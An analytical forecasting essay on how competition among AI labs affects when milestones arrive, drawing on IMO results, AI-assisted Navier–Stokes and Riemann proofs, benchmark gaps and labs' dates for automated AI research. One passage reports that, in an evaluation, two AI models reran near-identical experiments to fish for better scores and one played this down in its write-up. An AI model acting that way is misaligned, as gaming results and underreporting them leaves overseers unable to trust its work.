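In 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for the world's best school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%. Christiano had first said under 4%, but raised it after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs, as he explained on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

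In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes formal proofs, helped solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI noted that no AI had reached gold, and that the best general-purpose language models could solve two of six problems in a similar American contest.

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Math Olympiad, and Google DeepMind announced one two days later. Both had solved five problems, with proofs written in ordinary language. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that an experimental reasoning model had worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Wei also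 said the model's method was not specific to mathematics. Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini that explores several solutions in parallel.

The two-day gap is very weak evidence of the labs' relative speed, because the contest takes place once a year. A lab that was good enough in September 2024 had to wait until July 2025 to show it, so the real gap could have been anything up to about a year.

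The success of both labs is more informative. If Christiano's 8% had come from two independent labs with equal chances, each would have had a 4.1% chance, and both would have succeeded about once in 600 tries. Yudkowsky's 16% gives about once in 140. It is much more likely that something common to both labs made the problem easier than either forecaster expected. The obvious candidate is the reasoning model, which had spread through the industry since o1. As with the COVID-19 vaccines, the shared cause helped everyone.

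### Navier–Stokes in September and November 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

The problem has several versions. Navier–Stokes includes viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. The related Euler equations leave it out, which makes a blowup easier to produce. Some versions also add an outside force. The prize rules allow one if it is smooth, though many mathematicians thought the question without a force was the real one.

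Two teams solved different versions of the problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked privately, using several companies' AI models. The other team, at OpenAI, used the company's own agents.

| Blowup proved | Team | Found | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, with a smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 15 August | 7 September |
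| Euler, with no force | OpenAI | Early September | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth force | OpenAI | 5 September | 8 September |
| Euler, with no force | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | By 20 November | 20 November |
| Navier–Stokes, with no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | By 20 November | 20 November |

OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes result settled the prize problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents solved unforced Euler in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the start.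 Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars.

OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try different approaches, and passed the most useful ideas between them. The group that succeeded had received some of these ideas. A lab that has the resources to do this gets internally some of the benefit of having many teams, so each outside rival probably adds less.

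Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof used a different method from OpenAI's, rather than simply removing the force from OpenAI's proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby.

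A blowup with no force also settles the prize problem, since the rules allow the force to be zero. If OpenAI had never tried, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked at the same pace, the answer would have come by 20 November instead of 5 September, so OpenAI's work saved about eleven weeks on this estimate. The real figure could be larger or smaller, because OpenAI's announcement may have hurried the pair or taught them something.

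### Whether ideas passed between the teams

Both teams knew the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had published a way to build a blowup from infinitely many layers of flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that each layer needed only a smooth force, but the total force was not smooth. Both teams found ways around this problem. The European Mathematical Society (2026) traces OpenAI's strategy to published work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

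Buckmaster suspected a more direct connection. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project, and almost nobody else he knew of was trying a smooth force. He wrote that hearing OpenAI's proof used one was "a bright red flag", according to Live Science. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

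OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the Euler proof used totally different means from theirs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, although the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day it said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. Those two months include the pair's Euler breakthrough in August but not their earlier drafts.

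The public evidence doesn't settle whether there was a leak. The published work could explain the similar methods without one, and OpenAI's agents could read a saved copy of the internet. But OpenAI says a rumour about a rival's success prompted it to start, so some information did pass between the teams. OpenAI may have needed only the news that someone had succeeded.

### The Riemann hypothesis

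On the day of the November blowup results, Alpöge released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Tao wrote that, on very early analysis, the proof seemed to draw on the full power of modern work in several areas of number theory.

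No rival proof is known. OpenAI had tried every open Millennium problem in September, but within days it moved agents from the others to Navier–Stokes. Two weeks after Alpöge's release, outsiders knew only that the gap to the next lab was at least two weeks. They may never learn more, because a rival has little reason to finish a proof that is already public. Lists of measured gaps therefore tend to omit races with a clear winner, which makes the average listed gap too small.

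### Gaps across many tests

Benchmarks partly avoid this problem, because labs keep releasing models after a rival has passed a given score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI lists each model's score and release date, so readers can see when each lab passed a given level.

| Lab | First model at 150 | Days after the first lab | First model at 155 | Days after the first lab |
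|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 0 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 103 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 182 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 244 | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 62 |

The gap between the first lab and the middle one depends heavily on the score level used to measure it. If SpaceXAI is the fifth lab and reached both levels later than the third lab did, the gap was six months at 150 points but two weeks at 155. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.89 in November 2025, and another 0.11 points would have cut the six-month gap to three and a half months. The scores are uncertain by several points, far more than 0.11.

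A third measurement is how long each model stays in the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year and o1 for just over three months. Seven weeks is only a rough estimate of the gap between the first two labs, because a lab sometimes overtakes its own model. The next table converts these measurements and the release dates of the first reasoning models into months saved.

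| Measurement | Gap | Implied saving with equal labs |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching 150 points | 6.0 months, first to middle | 6.0 months |
| Reaching 155 points | 0.5 months, first to middle | 0.5 months |
| Time in the lead | 1.6 months, first to second | 2.8 months |
| First public reasoning model | 2.9 months, first to middle of six | 2.9 months |

The four figures average about three months, but they overlap in time and are too few for a precise estimate. In the five-lab example, saving three months would offset a quarter of the 12-month slippage and correspond to a ρ of about 0.92.

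The gaps are small given how long the labs have been competing. A lab's index score reflects everything it has achieved so far, so years of separate luck could have left the labs far apart. Either they had little separate luck or copying kept narrowing the gaps. The spread of reasoning models from lab to lab shows that copying was at least part of the reason, so the estimate of three months is more likely to be too low than too high.

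### Open and Chinese models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Epoch AI earlier found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months. Its later analysis, which covers models released since January 2026, found a gap of four months, or 8 points. Chinese labs make most of the leading open models, so this is also a rough measure of the gap between American and Chinese labs. Amodei's estimate of that gap is longer, at 6 to 12 months at most.

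Converting points into months can give quite different answers. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The first Chinese models on its list to reach 150 points, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, came out on 20 April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5. Two weeks earlier, another Chinese model, GLM-5.1, had fallen 0.06 points short of that level.

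Labs far behind the leaders do little to bring the first finish forward. If competition among the leading labs saves three months, that implies each lab's own delays have a standard deviation of about 2.6 months. Adding an equally good second lab to a single leader would then save about six weeks. Adding one that is on average four months slower would save about a week, and one that is eight months slower would save less than a day. Labs that far behind are mainly useful as a backup if the leaders stop, and how useful they would be then depends on how much they learn from the leaders' models.

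### What release dates hide

Labs often have better models than the ones they sell. OpenAI said the model that solved Navier–Stokes was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its newest public model at the time. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) notes that closed labs hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the real gap between closed and open models is probably wider than the measured one.

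Release dates can understate or overstate the gap between the leading labs. If the leader keeps a finished model private for three months and the middle lab releases its own immediately, a real gap of three months looks like zero. If the leader releases its model immediately and the others wait, the gap looks larger than it is.

Companies also time their announcements to match each other's. OpenAI and Anthropic passed 155 points on the same day, which would be unlikely if each had released its model when it was ready. In mathematics, the first two announcements about blowup came 12 hours apart, although the teams had found their main results three weeks apart. Rivalry affected the November announcement too. Buckmaster explained why he and Alpöge had published an unpolished paper: "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes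 Proof*).

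## Announced dates for automated AI research

OpenAI plans to have an AI that can do AI research on its own by March 2028. If it runs as late as large projects usually do, another lab may get there first, and the measured gaps between labs suggest that this would recover a few months of the delay. A forecast based on OpenAI's date would therefore add its likely delay and then subtract those months. A forecast that extends a trend in record scores doesn't need this subtraction, because the records already come from whichever lab is ahead.

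### What the companies said

In January 2025 Amodei said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he said, more cautiously, "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes both statements in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on how uncertain such dates are.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). On its website, Anthropic introduced the same submission by saying "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The website wording is a forecast, whereas the submission describes only an early possibility, so quoting the website makes the company look bolder.

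The description of OpenAI's dates changed in a similar way as the dates spread. In October 2025 Altman set out two "internal goals" in a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) and added, "We may totally fail at this goal". The Information described the same dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

| Company | Date of statement | Statement | Position in early December 2026 |
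|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (Elon Musk) | March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027 | About a year left |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Falling due |
| Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) | 2025 | An automated AI researcher is "a few years away" | Too vague to check |
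| OpenAI (Altman) | October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI (Altman) | October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 | Not yet due |

Anthropic's date is the hardest to judge. Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any computer interface that a person can, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. Success in a single field, such as mathematics, would meet only part of the first requirement. By August 2026, Anthropic was stating on its website that it expected systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners "in many fields" within "the next few years". This is a later date for a slightly easier milestone, although the original date could still be right.

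### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its first goal, an AI research intern. It defined this as an AI that people can direct to do "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Altman's post had not defined the term, so OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured its own progress. The definition describes an intern fairly, but this success is weaker evidence of good planning than a thesis handed in on time, because a student cannot decide what counts as a submitted thesis.

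Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The two statements can both be true, because the threshold and the intern goal are different tests. Together, they show that reaching the goal did not require a model that met OpenAI's "High" threshold.

OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks without human intervention when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

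The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Whether these figures support the claim depends heavily on human direction. Suppose a task of a few days consists of three steps, each taking a person four to eight hours. If an agent had an independent 35% chance of completing each step, it would finish the whole task unaided about 4% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, since an agent that can do one step of a project is more likely to manage the next. A person who corrects the agent after each step can raise the chance much further. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks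 over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, though its definition still counts such tasks.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test they ran for Epoch AI. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a GPU (the type of chip used to train AI) and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after pre-training. They then compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. At best, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for the extra time Sol's method needed. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

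Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Someone would have had to check all of this work, and that checking reduces the time an automated researcher saves.

Even GPT-6 Astra, which had probably learned the human method during training, fell short of the paper's result. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but call progress exceptionally fast. Their comparison is demanding, because they chose a method good enough to publish, and most human attempts to invent one also fail.

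This test is closer to the 2028 goal than to the intern goal. An intern can work on someone else's question, whereas Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own. OpenAI's staff still complain about their agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. In interviews, they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce important pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The agents are therefore contributing more to the kind of work the 2028 goal requires.

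### Different tests at different labs

By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. In June, Anthropic said that humans made a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder.

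These percentages cannot show which lab is ahead, since a lab can lead on one and trail on another. Without a common test, the first lab to announce an automated researcher may simply have the easiest definition. A forecaster who accepts each lab's own announcement will then date the milestone too early. Adding more labs makes this error worse, because it becomes more likely that one of them uses an easy definition.

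### Which plan to measure against

The dates companies announce create a similar problem even when all the labs agree on the milestone. In the 24-month example with ρ = 0.5, on average a single lab finishes at month 36 and the first of five labs finishes at month 28.6. Suppose the labs' plans vary around 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months, for reasons unrelated to how fast they work. For example, one chief executive may be more cautious than another or may be trying to raise money.

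The earliest of five plans is then, on average,

24 − 6 × 1.163 = 17.0 months

The first lab finishes 4.6 months later than the typical plan and 11.6 months later than the earliest plan. Competition has therefore offset most of the 12-month delay relative to the typical plan, but almost none of it relative to the earliest.

The reason is that the boldest plan is also the lowest of five draws. Let S be the average slippage, d the standard deviation of each lab's own delays, and q the standard deviation of the plans. The boldest plan comes before the average plan by q·mₙ, and the first finish comes before the average finish by d·mₙ, so

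expected delay beyond the boldest plan = S − (d − q)mₙ

In this example, d is 9 × √0.5, or 6.4 months, only slightly more than the 6 months for q, so adding labs hardly reduces the delay. With ten labs, the first finish moves to month 26.2 and the boldest plan to month 14.8, so the delay is still 11.4 months. If plans vary more than the labs' own delays, adding labs makes the industry look more delayed.

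The lab with the boldest plan usually does not finish first. If plans contain no information about speed, that lab is expected to finish at month 36, like any other, which is 19 months after its own date. Plans probably contain some information, as the thesis students' plans did. If the correlation between a lab's plan and its own delays were 0.5, the boldest lab would finish at about month 32, or 15 months late. The industry's delay would remain 11.6 months, because the correlation affects which lab is likely to finish first but not when the first lab finishes.

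Quoting only the most optimistic lab makes it more likely that the quoted date is wrong. That lab's date is early partly because the lab may be fast and partly because it has underestimated the work, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two. Musk's date for AI smarter than any human has already passed, and in October 2026 much newer models still could not match the human method in Owen and Bye's test. That miss is weak evidence about OpenAI's 2028 plan, just as a delay at OpenAI would be weak evidence about whether Anthropic can automate AI research first.

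A fair comparison would use the median of several companies' planned dates for the same milestone, but xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have given dates for different milestones. OpenAI's March 2028 goal is the only one in the table that gives a month for automated AI research itself, which makes it useful, though it may be more ambitious than a typical plan.

### Trends in record scores

Many forecasters ignore company plans and extend a trend in what the best models can do. One popular trend is the growth of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models since 2024,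 or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

These trends are based on the leading models, whichever lab made them. Understanding AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4 at 4 minutes, o1 at 40 minutes and GPT-5 at 3 hours, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. That was twice the estimate for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. The record rose in this case because there was more than one lab, so the trend line already includes the benefit that the many-labs argument describes.

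Suppose the record time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, and automating some kind of research requires a horizon eight times as long as today's record. That is three doublings, so the first lab gets there in 10.5 months. If the average lab is three months behind, it takes 13.5 months. A forecaster who starts with the average lab should subtract three months to get the date for the first lab. Starting with the record already accounts for that lead, so subtracting another three months would count it twice and give 7.5 months.

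A trend forecast also doesn't need the usual extra time for the planning fallacy, because the past scores come from models that labs finished and so already reflect any delays. Both corrections apply only to forecasts based on plans.

A change in the number of serious competitors still requires a correction. If the standard deviation is 2.6 months, as the measured gaps imply, going from five equal labs to ten would bring the first finish forward by about one month, and going from five to two would delay it by about a month and a half.

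The choice of trend matters far more. With a doubling time of seven months, the eightfold increase takes 21 months instead of 10.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of four measures. The faster trend is therefore the better guide for now. A forecaster must also decide what score would amount to automated research. Progress on software tasks with clear answers may not bring the judgment that OpenAI's agents still lack.

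### When the trend comes from one lab

METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Part of Anthropic's gain may have come from overtaking its rivals, and the field as a whole cannot gain that way.

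A lab chosen for its recent speed has probably had some good luck, just as a lab chosen for its early announced date has probably been optimistic. The trend across labs is therefore a safer basis for forecasting the first success than the trend at the lab that has improved fastest recently. But Anthropic has also released the top-ranked public model, and METR's study included unreleased models that outsiders would otherwise miss, so Anthropic's results deserve more weight than those of a lab picked at random.

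Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection that Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI.) Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If so, Anthropic would reach something like OpenAI's goal about three months before OpenAI's deadline, and a delay at OpenAI would not change when that level of automation first arrived.

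### Positions on the number of labs

Forecasters don't seem to have published a detailed argument that having many labs makes an early success more likely. Readers have to reconstruct it from the statistics of the earliest finish among several labs and from how forecasters frame their questions.

The reply is that the labs' failures are not independent. People have made a similar argument about research methods in online debates on AI timelines. One participant argued that many promising experiments remained untried, but that their failures would be related. If scaling up stopped producing new abilities, the remaining experiments would also be less likely to succeed. The same reasoning applies to labs that all depend on scaling.

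The AI Futures Project's forecasts are already for whichever lab reaches a milestone first. Its scenario *AI 2027* follows a fictional leading company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, forecasts when an AI system will first be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Any lab's system counts, so moving his forecast earlier because there are many labs would count their effect twice.

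The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and experienced forecasters, has framed questions the same way. In its 2022 tournament, it asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the first lab to do so would settle the answer. A forecaster might still think mainly about one company when choosing a date, but correcting for that would require knowing how each forecaster reasoned.

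The people who expect the earliest dates mostly rely on acceleration, not on the number of labs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's study that AI has made Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as fast. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, she reasons, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Assuming that researchers' work and compute for experiments matter about equally, researchers' effective speed must have risen by the square of that number, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because ideas become harder to find as research advances.

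Cotra writes that if this acceleration continues to compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She would reach much the same conclusion if Anthropic had no rivals. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

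Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's results than many, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's forecast is a reminder that experienced forecasters can underestimate the pace of progress, as they did with the vaccines, as well as overestimate it. However, METR could not run a controlled experiment, and outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence.

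Ord argues for much more uncertainty about the whole question. He cites a distribution in which Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of success by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI that transforms the world, was 2038. Recent progress is a reason to move these dates earlier, but a few months gained from competition would still be small compared with the disagreement over dates.

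In the model of shared and own delays, uncertainty about how hard the problem is belongs to the shared part. If that uncertainty has a standard deviation of five years and each lab's own delays have a standard deviation of 2.6 months, the correlation between labs, ρ, is about 0.998. Having five labs instead of one still saves three months on average, because the saving depends only on the own delays, but it does very little to narrow the range of possible dates. Someone who expects automated research in 20 years should not shorten that to two because five companies are trying.

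### A range for March 2028

Suppose OpenAI takes 50% longer than planned, as the labs do in the 24-month example. The planned time is 29 months, from the end of October 2025 to the end of March 2028, so the expected finish is 43.5 months after the announcement, in mid-June 2029. Suppose also that four other equally good labs have the same expected date, and that the spread is still a quarter of the average. The table gives the correction for three values of ρ.

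| Correlation ρ | Months saved by having five labs | Expected first finish | Delay beyond March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.2 | 11.3 | Early July 2028 | 3.2 months |
| Middle: 0.5 | 8.9 | Mid-September 2028 | 5.6 months |
| High: 0.92 | 3.6 | Late February 2029 | 10.9 months |
| One lab alone | 0 | Mid-June 2029 | 14.5 months |

A value as low as 0.2 would require most delays to be like DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei chips or OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, neither of which stopped other labs. That is unlikely because the labs share many methods and suppliers.

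The case for the middle value of ρ is that labs can take a different route when one is blocked, as OpenAI did with reasoning models. Rivals then copied its success, so the measured gaps may make ρ look higher than it is.

The high value comes from those gaps, which are the only direct measurements among the three kinds of evidence and put the saving at roughly three months. Shortages of compute also support the high value, since OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes others. With some allowance for copying, a saving of three to six months seems most likely, which would put the first finish between mid-December 2028 and mid-March 2029.

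These dates depend heavily on the assumed 50% overrun, which does not come from data on AI labs. OpenAI's announcement that it met its first goal on time and the faster progress at Anthropic are some reason to assume a smaller overrun. With an overrun of 25% and the same spread in months, every date in the table is just over seven months earlier. The first of five labs would then finish in mid-July 2028 at the high correlation and about seven weeks before OpenAI's deadline at the middle correlation.
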